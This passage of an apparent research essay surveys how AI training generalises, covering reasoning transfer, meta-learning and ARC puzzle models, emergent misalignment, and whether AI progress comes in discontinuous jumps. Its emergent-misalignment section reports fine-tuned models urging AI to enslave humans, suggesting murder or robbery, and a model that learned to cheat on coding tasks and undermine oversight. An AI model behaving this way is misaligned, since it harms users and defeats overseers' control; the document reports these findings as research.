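DeepSeek had already begun to broaden its training with R1. R1-Zero could solve competition problems, but it mixed English with Chinese and won only 25% of comparisons on a test of general replies. To fix this, the company trained for the missing skills directly instead of relying on transfer from mathematics. It fine-tuned its base model on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning with rewards for helpfulness as well as correctness. The finished R1 won 88% of comparisons.

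This resembles Ngo's task-based approach, in which developers optimise a system for each job, except that all the jobs share one network. A model that has practised hundreds of tasks may be good at all of them without generalising beyond them. To find out whether it generalises, researchers would need to keep whole types of task out of its training and test it on those.

### Where transfer occurs

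How far a gain spreads depends strongly on the domain.

| Domain | Effect of training on other tasks |
|---|---|
| Other kinds of mathematics | Clear gains, though part of the improvement is learning the answer format (*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*) |
| Programming exercises and science questions | Gains in several experiments, but hard mathematics problems can reduce scores on easy programming tests (Huan and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues) |
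| Logic puzzles, simulating code and reading tables | Little gain without direct practice (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Following instructions | Almost no change after reasoning practice (Huan and colleagues, Guo and colleagues) |
| Open-ended replies | Small or mixed effects from checkable problems (Guo and colleagues, *Where and What to Reward?*) |

Transfer between mathematics and open-ended chat can be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training on chat improved performance in mathematics, but rewards from an answer-checking program soon stopped improving open-ended replies, whatever prompts the researchers used. Those replies kept improving only when the reward came from a network that judged their quality.

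Long practical tasks remain the largest gap in this evidence. *Where and What to Reward?* tested only single replies, and Huan and colleagues' planning test consists of questions about plans that the model doesn't have to carry out. None of these experiments measured whether practice on short, checkable problems helps a model run a project for days, when it must decide what to do next and may not learn for a long time whether it chose well.

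## Small networks trained to recombine rules and solve grid puzzles

When a language model trained on mathematics gets better at programming, the improvement may come from its earlier training data. That cannot explain generalisation in networks that start from random weights and train on only one family of problems. Researchers have trained such networks to follow instructions in invented languages and to solve puzzles on coloured grids. The largest had 27 million weights, while GPT-3 had more than 6,000 times as many.

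### Learning an invented language

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks fail to explain a basic feature of human thought, which they called systematicity. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Nothing in a network's design guarantees that if it can handle the first sentence, it can also handle the second.

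In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested whether training could make a network generalise systematically when its design does not ensure this. They invented a language of seven words. Four stand for coloured circles, and the other three rearrange or repeat those circles. In one version, "dax" means red, "wif" green, "lug" blue and "zup" yellow, and the other three words work as follows.

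- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" means red, red, red.
- "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green.
- "Kiki" swaps the phrases on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red.

"Wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore means blue, green, red, green. Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 examples and asked them to carry out 10 new instructions. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, so any instruction that combined it with another word was new. People's answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the correct answer was longer than any in the examples. A standard transformer was trained on the same 14 examples ten separate times, and it got every new instruction wrong each time.

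Lake and Baroni then kept the transformer and changed how they trained it. They created 100,000 sets of rules, each defining a different small language. Each training problem gave the network some examples from one language, followed by a new instruction. "Fep" might mean blue in one problem and "repeat twice" in the next, so the network had to work out the rules from the examples instead of memorising meanings. Learning how to learn in this way is called meta-learning, and Lake and Baroni call their version meta-learning for compositionality. They froze the network's 1.4 million weights before testing it on the language that people had learned, which they had left out of training.

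The best network got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answer. When the researchers sampled answers from its probabilities instead, it got 82.4% right, and 77.8% of the longer answers. It also made some of the same mistakes as people. For example, giving exactly one circle for each word accounted for 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the network's. This resemblance is weak evidence that the network works like a human mind, because the researchers had replaced about a fifth of the correct answers in its training with typical human mistakes.

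The method also helped with an existing test in which a network translates commands into actions. After seeing "jump" only by itself, the network has to carry out commands such as "jump around right twice". Meta-learning cut the error rate from 99% with ordinary training to 0.2%. But the network failed every time the sequence of actions was longer than any in training. In a second test, the network had to give the logical meaning of English sentences, and it failed completely on three types of new sentence structure. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their method works only on new problems of the same general kind as those the network has practised.

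### Gaps within the practised family

Later tests found failures even in the language that the network seemed to have mastered. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reported that the network could not combine rules reliably. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, examined a version that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They kept the original examples and tested 100 new instructions with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network got the same 51 instructions right and the same 25 wrong under every assignment. On the other 24, its success depended on which word stood for which colour.

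Changing one word could make the network fail. In the version of the language described above, it could handle "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". When the first word became "dax", it was right for only 46% of the assignments, or 70% counting a second way of grouping the words. It got the new instruction right 62% of the time when the colour it had seen only in isolation was green, but 16% of the time when it was yellow. Presenting the examples in random order helped, but yellow remained the hardest colour. The rules treat all colours alike, so a learner that fully grasped them would do equally well with each.

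The network had been trained only on rules that produce two to eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that it could learn a word that repeats a circle up to eight times, but not one that repeats it nine times or leaves a single circle unchanged. They also trained a new network without any rules that produce four circles, and it could not reliably learn to repeat a circle four times. They did not test people on these problems, but someone who can repeat a circle three or five times can surely repeat it four times.

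In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed that the training method also works with shapes on a grid. In one problem, L-shaped objects might move down, green objects might flip over, and objects near a grey one might grow. The examples show each rule alone and in pairs, and the network must then apply all three to one object. A network with 5.7 million weights was right 87% of the time on average, on sets of three changes that were not in its training data. Without the examples of paired rules, its accuracy fell to 21%, so most of its success depended on seeing the rules already combined in pairs.

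General language models of the time, such as GPT-4o, solved fewer than 3% of these problems. A specialised model with 8 billion weights solved 0.7%, but this rose to 78% after further training on each problem's examples. The small network did about as well on the same problems.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* similarly reports that meta-learning let a network handle new combinations of colours and animals. In each case, the researchers trained a new network on the new material. None of the experiments showed that a network trained to combine words could also combine shapes, so they are evidence that the training algorithm is general, but not that any single trained network is.

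### Puzzles that each have their own rule

The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, involve more varied rules. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. For example, the second grid in every pair might be a copy of the first with all the enclosed areas filled in yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and has two attempts to get every cell correct. Because the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, remembering earlier answers helps little. The average online worker solves 77% of one public set, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

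ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, contains harder puzzles than ARC-AGI-1, and they often combine several rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, but warns that scores below 5% on the newer benchmark are probably noise. AI systems have since come close to human performance on ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes this mainly to using more computation while solving each puzzle, rather than more training beforehand.

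### A network that revises its answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that a network with 27 million weights and no language training scored 40.3% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They compared this with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini, but o3-mini's score came from a different, partly hidden set of puzzles.

The network has two connected parts, one fast and one slow. The fast part updates its numbers several times before the slow part updates once. Wang and colleagues modelled this on the brain, where some regions work more slowly than others. An outer loop feeds the result back into the network so that it can revise its answer up to 16 times. During training, the weights change after every attempt, so the network learns to improve unfinished answers.

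In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports its own tests of HRM. On the partly hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly below o3-mini, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then varied one part of the method at a time, using the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| A standard transformer of the same size instead of the two-speed network | At most about 5 points lower |
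| One revision of each answer instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Up to eight attempts at each answer instead of one | Twice as high |
| Training on the 400 evaluation puzzles alone, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
| 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

The altered copies are rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of the puzzles, which give the network more to practise on.

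The brain-inspired design that Wang and colleagues emphasised therefore contributed little, while the outer loop contributed a great deal. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise notes that in later analyses the repetition mattered more than the hierarchy. The loop also mattered more during training than during testing. ARC Prize trained one network with up to 16 attempts per answer and another with one, then allowed each a single attempt on the test. The first scored more than 15 points higher. Learning to correct its partial answers had evidently improved its first attempts.

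### Training on the evaluation puzzles' examples

The training data for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model included the example pairs from the 400 evaluation puzzles. This was fair, because the answers to the test grids stayed hidden and anyone who solves a puzzle has to look at its examples. But it changes what the score means, because the model learns from the examples during training, whereas a person studies them and then applies the rule. When tested, the model receives only the test grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, and it applies the rule that its weights store for that code. It cannot attempt a new puzzle until someone trains it on that puzzle's examples.

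The score is therefore evidence that the training algorithm can extract a rule from very few examples, but not that the trained network can. ARC Prize compares the method to CompressARC, in which Liao and Gu train a separate network on each puzzle. Each network has only 76,000 weights, yet together they solve at least 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

ARC Prize guesses that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model would also score about 21% if it trained on one puzzle at a time. If so, training on 400 puzzles together added about 10 points, and the 560 extra puzzles added another 10. These gains would be transfer between puzzles with different rules, but ARC Prize measured only the second.

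### A smaller network with a simpler loop

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has a single network of only two layers. It keeps three sets of numbers: the puzzle *x*, the current answer *y* and some working notes *z*. Calling the network *f*, each cycle has two stages:

1. Update the notes six times, with *z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*).
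2. Update the answer once, with *y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*).

The model runs three cycles per round and up to 16 rounds per puzzle, so it can use the same two layers up to 336 times. The table compares the two models' percentages of correct answers.

| Puzzle | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny Recursive Model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (public set) | 40.3 | 44.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (public set) | 5.0 | 7.8 |
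| Large mazes | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| Very hard sudokus | 55.0 | 87.4 |

The version that solved the ARC-AGI puzzles had 7 million weights. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that this work won the competition's first prize for papers.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model saves memory by calculating how to adjust its weights from only the last steps of its reasoning, while the Tiny Recursive Model uses a whole cycle. This small change had a particularly large effect on sudoku accuracy, which fell from 87.4% to 56.5% when Jolicoeur-Martineau reversed it. Doubling the number of layers also reduced accuracy, probably because a larger network can more easily memorise the 1,000 training puzzles instead of learning how to solve new ones.

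The network design that worked best on sudoku replaced attention with a simpler calculation, but when Jolicoeur-Martineau trained that design on mazes, it solved none. She trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle, so her results do not show that learning sudoku helps with mazes.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a trained copy of the model published by ARC Prize. The model scored 40% when it solved 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and chose the most common answer, but 29% when it solved each puzzle once. It had reached 38% by the first of its repeated steps, so later steps added little. When the researchers gave it the wrong puzzle code or a blank one, it scored zero. This is expected, because the network never sees the examples while solving a puzzle, but it confirms that the model shares its predecessor's main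 limitation.

Small networks can still take a lot of computation to train. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that training a Tiny Recursive Model took more than 48 hours on four powerful processors, well beyond what the ARC Prize competition allowed.

### Better learning without broader knowledge

A modest change to a training procedure can turn complete failure into near-perfect performance, or double a score, without any broad training beforehand. Lake and Baroni's network reached the middle grade of generalisation because it could learn an unfamiliar language from a few examples with its weights frozen. The two grid-puzzle models needed further training for every new rule. None of these networks became competent outside the family of problems it was trained on.

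They also fit poorly with Yudkowsky's claim that breadth arrives as a by-product. Natural selection never rewarded apes for doing nuclear physics, but Lake and Baroni trained their network to combine rules, the skill they later tested. Their success fits Christiano's view that developers mostly get what they train for.

Small networks may also be too limited to show broad effects. A network trained on only eight invented words and six colours cannot answer questions about chemistry, however well it combines them. The transformer's advantage over earlier designs was also modest in small experiments and grew with the amount of computation. Lake and Baroni suggest alternating their training method with next-word prediction in a large language model. Comparing that model with an identical one trained only on next-word prediction would show whether practice at combining invented words improves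 reasoning about real subjects.

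## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour widely

A large language model already knows something about almost every subject, unlike the small networks trained on invented languages and grid puzzles, and fine-tuning it on one subject can change how it responds on all the others. This may change the model's behaviour (what it tends to do when someone asks an ordinary question) without changing its ability (what it can do under the best conditions). If a hotel tells a bilingual receptionist to answer every call in French, her behaviour changes on every call, but she has not learned any French.

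### Learning to follow instructions

GPT-3 had learned only to continue a text, so it often failed to do what users asked. When someone asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good replies to some of a set of 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate such replies. The contractors also ranked the model's own replies. The team trained a second network to predict these rankings, then used its predictions as the reward to train the model further with reinforcement learning.

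More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and very little of it concerned code. Yet the model could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer programs. Training the final model took about 1.6% as much computation as training GPT-3.

The team gives examples of this wider obedience but no success rates. InstructGPT often replied in English to a request in another language. GPT-3 could also do these tasks if users worded their prompts carefully, and it answered the team's sample question about code correctly about half the time. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A better prompt changes no weights, so at least part of the improvement came from abilities that GPT-3 already had.

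Reinforcement learning even lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Adding more next-word prediction to the training reversed much, but not all, of the decline.

The training was also narrower in language than in subject matter, since the prompts asked for stories, summaries, advice and many other things. This variety probably helped. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned two other copies of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different public collection of language tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to theirs nearly four times out of five.

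### Harmful answers from flawed code

In February 2025, researchers reported a more surprising case, in which they fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws. This training could also make the models misaligned outside coding, meaning that their behaviour conflicted with what people want from them. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*.

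The dataset contained 6,000 requests for programming help. Each reply consisted only of code with a security flaw, and neither the request nor the reply mentioned security. For example, a user might ask for a function that copies a file, and the code would also let anyone on the computer change the copy. After training on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

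The team then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or suggested that a user who was tired of their husband hire a killer. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. The team discarded incoherent answers and counted the remaining answers that scored below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

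The effect is real, but these rates depend heavily on the questions, so no single percentage describes its size. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee noted that on 48 further questions, chosen in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. The researchers replied with much higher rates for GPT-4.1. Asking for the answer as Python code also raised the rate in all the models.

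### The same code for a class

Betley and colleagues compared the model with others that they had fine-tuned on slightly different data.

| Training data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Flawed code in reply to ordinary requests | Misaligned answers 20% of the time |
| Secure code in reply to similar requests | No similar misalignment |
| The same flawed code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach a class | No similar misalignment |
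| Replies that comply with harmful requests | Complies with harmful requests, but shows no similar misalignment |

The teaching version is the most informative because its replies contained exactly the same code as the original dataset, and only the users' requests differed. Learning to write flawed code was therefore not enough to make a model misaligned. The researchers conclude that the apparent intent behind a reply matters. Giving someone flawed code without warning is malicious or at least careless, but giving it to a teacher who asked for it is helpful.

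A referee objected that this attributes too much understanding to the model. The mention of a class might just be a strong, harmless cue that prevents the wider effect. Either way, the result depends on both the code and what it implies in context.

The last row of the table helps to rule out the explanation that the training only removed the model's safeguards. Models trained to comply with harmful requests had lost their safeguards but did not give malicious advice unprompted. The models trained on flawed code usually still refused harmful requests. Betley and colleagues also found misaligned answers from a base model that had no safety training, although they had to put the questions inside a programming task because the model answered everything with code.

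Training data without code can also cause misalignment. The team told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" while continuing sequences of numbers, then removed that instruction from the data. The sequences often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. A fresh copy of GPT-4o trained on nearly 15,000 of these sequences also became misaligned, mainly when questions were formatted like the training data.

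### From one bad answer to a kind of speaker

According to the leading explanation, a base model learns to represent many kinds of speaker, often called personas, because it predicts text better if it can tell what kind of person is speaking. The web text it is trained on contains the words of doctors, novelists, fraudsters and fictional villains. Fine-tuning on flawed code makes the malicious personas more likely, so the model behaves badly on other subjects too.

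A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model assigns a 0.1% probability to a programmer being malicious and 99.9% to the programmer being careful. Suppose also that malicious programmers write flawed code 80% of the time and careful ones 5%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that its author is malicious by 0.80/0.05, or 16, so three raise the probability from 0.1% to about 80%. If a teacher has asked for flawed code, both kinds of programmer would supply it equally often, so the odds stay the same.

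Fine-tuning does not literally do this calculation, and it needs far more examples. By this reasoning, flawed programs placed in a prompt should also have the same effect, but according to one referee's summary of the experiments, they did not.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for personas inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that emergent misalignment did not depend on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to each set. Every set made the model misaligned. After training on bad advice about cars, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

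They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the numbers inside a language model into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They worked in four steps.

1. Measure how active each feature is before and after fine-tuning, using the questions that reveal misalignment.
2. Rank the 2.1 million features by how much their activity has increased, and keep the top 1,000.
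3. Artificially strengthen or weaken each of these while the model answers, a technique called steering, and keep the ten with the most effect on misalignment.
4. Read the texts that activate those ten most strongly, to find out what they represent.

The most effective feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other features responded to sarcasm or to deliberately bad advice. Different training sets activated different mixtures of features and led to somewhat different misbehaviour, so the misalignment probably doesn't depend on a single feature.

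Later studies support the idea that these features exist before fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with published weights. Steering a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the features' likely origin and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of a model's internal representation before the model becomes misaligned.

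In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, who supervised the *Nature* study, described a case that fits this account well. His team trained a model on harmless personal preferences that matched Adolf Hitler's, such as a favourite composer or soup, and the model began to identify itself as Hitler.

Fine-tuning may do more than select a persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether it also damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. The paper proposes adding a second training objective to preserve how the model portrays other characters, then checking whether the model's usual assistant persona still turns harmful.

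### How few weights need to change

The change inside the network can be tiny. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which Edward Turner and others produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, one of the many tables of numbers that make up a network. If the matrix *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights. A rank-1 adapter replaces it with

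*W* + *ba*ᵀ,

where *a* and *b* are lists of 5,000 numbers each. Training therefore sets only 10,000 numbers. For an input *x*, the adapter adds *b*(*a*ᵀ*x*) to the output. It calculates one number from the input and moves the output in one fixed direction by that amount.

An adapter this simple can only change how the rest of the network uses what it has already learned, because it can't hold much new knowledge about medicine, weapons or banking. Turner and colleagues found that models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of answers remained coherent.

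The effect is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on flawed code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, cutting the rate to 0.5%, but the model still wrote insecure code more often than it did after training on secure code. The health advice reduced the broad misalignment more than it reduced the insecure coding the model had first been trained on.

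### Why models learn the broad change

Fine-tuning a model to write flawed code can also change its behaviour on unrelated tasks, although the model could in principle learn only to write flawed code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts surveyed before they knew of this result failed to predict it.

To produce the narrow change, Soligo and colleagues had to add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions moved from its original ones. The broad solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one and was more robust to small disturbances to the network. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text the model had originally learned from.

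The narrow solution may be harder to learn because it needs an extra condition. "Give bad advice" is simpler than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". If all the training examples concern medicine, both rules fit them, and learning the exception does not reduce the loss. Training can then easily reduce the loss by using a direction that already affects many kinds of text.

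Wang and colleagues found related evidence in reinforcement learning, which gives a model a score but no answer to imitate. OpenAI's o3-mini still became broadly misaligned when they rewarded it for wrong answers. The scores contained very little information about how a malicious speaker behaves, so the model had probably learned most of this earlier. Some versions mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

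Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for a solution that fitted the data equally well and did less damage elsewhere, but they did not find a good one. The misalignment spread unevenly across questions, and a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would turn bad.

However, narrow misconduct does not always spread so far. A model trained by Wang and colleagues learned to cheat on real programming tasks and became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but it gave no misaligned answers on their main test.

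### Behaviour is not competence

A small change could affect so many subjects because the model was already competent in them. To give plausible but harmful medical advice, a model needs to know some medicine, and the 6,000 programming examples did not teach it any. In the *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues write that their models "harness existing capabilities and knowledge" to give harmful answers. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that the effect is usually stronger in larger and more capable models, as expected if it draws on what they already know.

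This makes emergent misalignment only indirect evidence for Yudkowsky's argument. He was explaining how apes that could not do nuclear physics had descendants who could, whereas GPT-4o could already discuss marriage and money before the narrow fine-tuning. Fine-tuning that makes a model malicious across many subjects has a broad effect, but it does not produce broad generalisation in the sense of new competence.

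The distinction between behaviour and ability is not perfectly sharp. One referee argued that refusing a request can count as a capability, and a model that follows instructions only after careful prompting is of little use to most people. It is similarly hard to tell whether reinforcement learning on mathematics creates abilities or brings out existing ones. But neither InstructGPT nor the misaligned models provide good evidence that fine-tuning added skill in a subject that the original model could not handle with any prompt.

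The case fits Ngo's account of human evolution, which emphasises small changes in motivation and attention, better than it fits Yudkowsky's. Fine-tuning shows that a small change can redirect a great deal of existing ability. In an infant, such a change also leads to years of further learning, so a change in behaviour eventually becomes a change in ability. The fine-tuned models did not keep learning in this way, because their weights stopped changing when the training ended.

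## Whether such changes arrive as jumps in AI progress

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on almost every subject, but it does not take AI as a whole beyond what earlier models could do. Yudkowsky's fifth premise is that developers will probably find a change that does take AI further, and that its effect will be abrupt. The history of other technologies gives some idea of how often to expect such jumps.

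### Leaps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridges to superconductors. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate it represented, then subtracted the time since the last record. They counted any result over ten years as a discontinuity, and called it "large" if it exceeded 100 years and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the record to fall plainly outside it.

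Twenty of the trends had a discontinuity of at least ten years, and 12 had a large, robust one. The large, robust ones all came from ten events, including the following:

| Event | What changed | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | A short message no longer took over a week to cross | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed rose to about four times that of the fastest liner | 351 |
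| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight rose from about 2 times that of TNT to 4,500 times | About 7,000 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | The highest temperature for superconduction passed 90 kelvin | 140 |

Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of ships. But aeroplanes could not fly 1,600 miles without landing until 1919, and 16 years of improvement had made them much faster by then, so the speed of ocean crossings jumped. Someone who followed both speed and range could have predicted this. An AI system could likewise improve steadily at many skills but be of little use for a job until it gained the last skill the job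 required.

Discontinuities were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. Grace found an average of 4.6 per trend across 16 such features and 0.7 per trend across the other 22 measures. Nuclear weapons, for example, were far more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives but not clearly cheaper for the same effect. A record on one AI benchmark may similarly exaggerate how much AI has improved overall.

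Discontinuities also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41.

The survey included two trends in AI, and neither had a jump equal to ten years of progress. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012, was at most a few years ahead of a very short trend. Christiano's estimate of the jump in Go, about ten years, would barely meet the ten-year threshold.

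### How much the base rate is worth

On average, each trend had about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years, which would make one in any given decade very unlikely. But this average may be too low, because it includes long stretches of ancient history with few data. The share of trends with such a discontinuity, 32%, may be too high, because AI Impacts (2019) was looking for discontinuities and warns that this probably skewed its cases heavily towards them.

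To avoid this bias, *a prior for technological discontinuities* takes 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities. It judges that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had a big one. It guesses that a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 8% of the sample. The sample is fairer, but one person made these judgements, mostly from Wikipedia articles, and admits to an interest in discontinuities that might lead to false positives.

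For AI, the author raised the estimate to 30%, with perhaps a 2% chance of a jump each year if AI is that kind of technology. Together these figures imply about a 5% chance in any one decade. The author says the adjustment has no principled basis, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

One commenter doubted that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is useful, since a few specialists may watch a number rise for years without knowing its importance, while everyone else is shocked by the result. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to know how much time governments will have to react. It matters less for Yudkowsky's argument, which is about how much a design change adds to what earlier systems could do.

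### Why progress is usually gradual

Most technologies combine many inventions and still work, less well, without some of them. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of guns. Early guns were worse than crossbows in some ways and better in others, and later inventions improved them bit by bit. The essay identifies two kinds of exception:

- **Few people are trying.** The Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession because very little of the world's research effort went into flight.
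- **The technology fails unless every part is in place.** A nuclear bomb with enough uranium but a faulty design might not explode at all.

The first exception should not apply to powerful AI because companies would already be spending enormous sums on it, as Christiano argued when he compared it with Go. If a small change brought a large gain cheaply, some company would probably have used an early version of it already. AI Impacts similarly argues that if adding computing power brought unusually large gains, developers would not wait until the last moment to add it.

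Yudkowsky replied that weaker versions can exist without having much effect. He and Christiano discussed AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The first version foreshadowed the second, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. An early version can also fail to attract the investment that a slightly better one would. For example, a company might spend $100 million to enlarge a system only after seeing an exciting result.

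Like his examples of Amazon and Bitcoin, these are better evidence of jumps in impact than in ability, because a researcher could test both versions of AlphaFold and measure the improvement.

### An undiscovered core of intelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that developers have missed a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in the genome, and people with the same brain design learned to farm, do science and build rockets. A program based on that algorithm could learn a new job as a person does, without engineers adapting it to the job.

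Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need very little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming GPU could train and run a system as capable and fast as a person. He thinks that once this kind of AI did anything impressive, researchers might need only 0 to 30 person-years to make it better than people at essentially everything, even if it did not redesign itself.

He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in highly profitable technologies are rare, but he does not accept that someone would already have found the algorithm. Mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a $1 million prize. The proof might still be short, because a simple idea can be very hard to find. Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases also came later than they could have.

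This is a good answer to the claim that competition must uncover every simple idea early. But it doesn't show that this particular idea exists, or that its first working version would be powerful. AI Impacts adds that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused discontinuities. The brain is also better evidence that one algorithm can learn many things than that it can learn them quickly, since a person takes about twenty years to become an engineer. A computer might learn faster, but Byrnes's estimates of processors and person-years are guesses.

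Byrnes's scenario is compatible with years of smooth progress in language models, because he expects the leap to come from a different method. However, the more capable language models become before then, the smaller the gap between the new system and the best existing one would be. Byrnes still expects a large gap because he thinks language models will never manage projects such as founding and running a billion-dollar company without human help.

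### Thresholds

A small improvement that crosses a threshold can also cause a leap. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, returns to the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Adding uranium smoothly raises *k*, the number of neutrons that each neutron produces.

Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, and each generation has *k* times as many as the last. With *k* = 0.99, the expected number after 1,000 generations is 0.04, so the reaction has almost certainly died out. With *k* = 1.01, the expected number is about 21 million. The individual collisions work the same way in both cases, but the small difference in *k* compounds over 1,000 generations.

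Even so, an engineer can predict when the reaction will sustain itself by tracking how many neutrons each starting neutron leads to. Below *k* = 1, this total averages 1/(1 − *k*), counting the starting neutron, so it is 10 at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. But the warning may be short. Yudkowsky pointed out that a nearly critical reactor existed before Fermi's became critical, but only an hour earlier.

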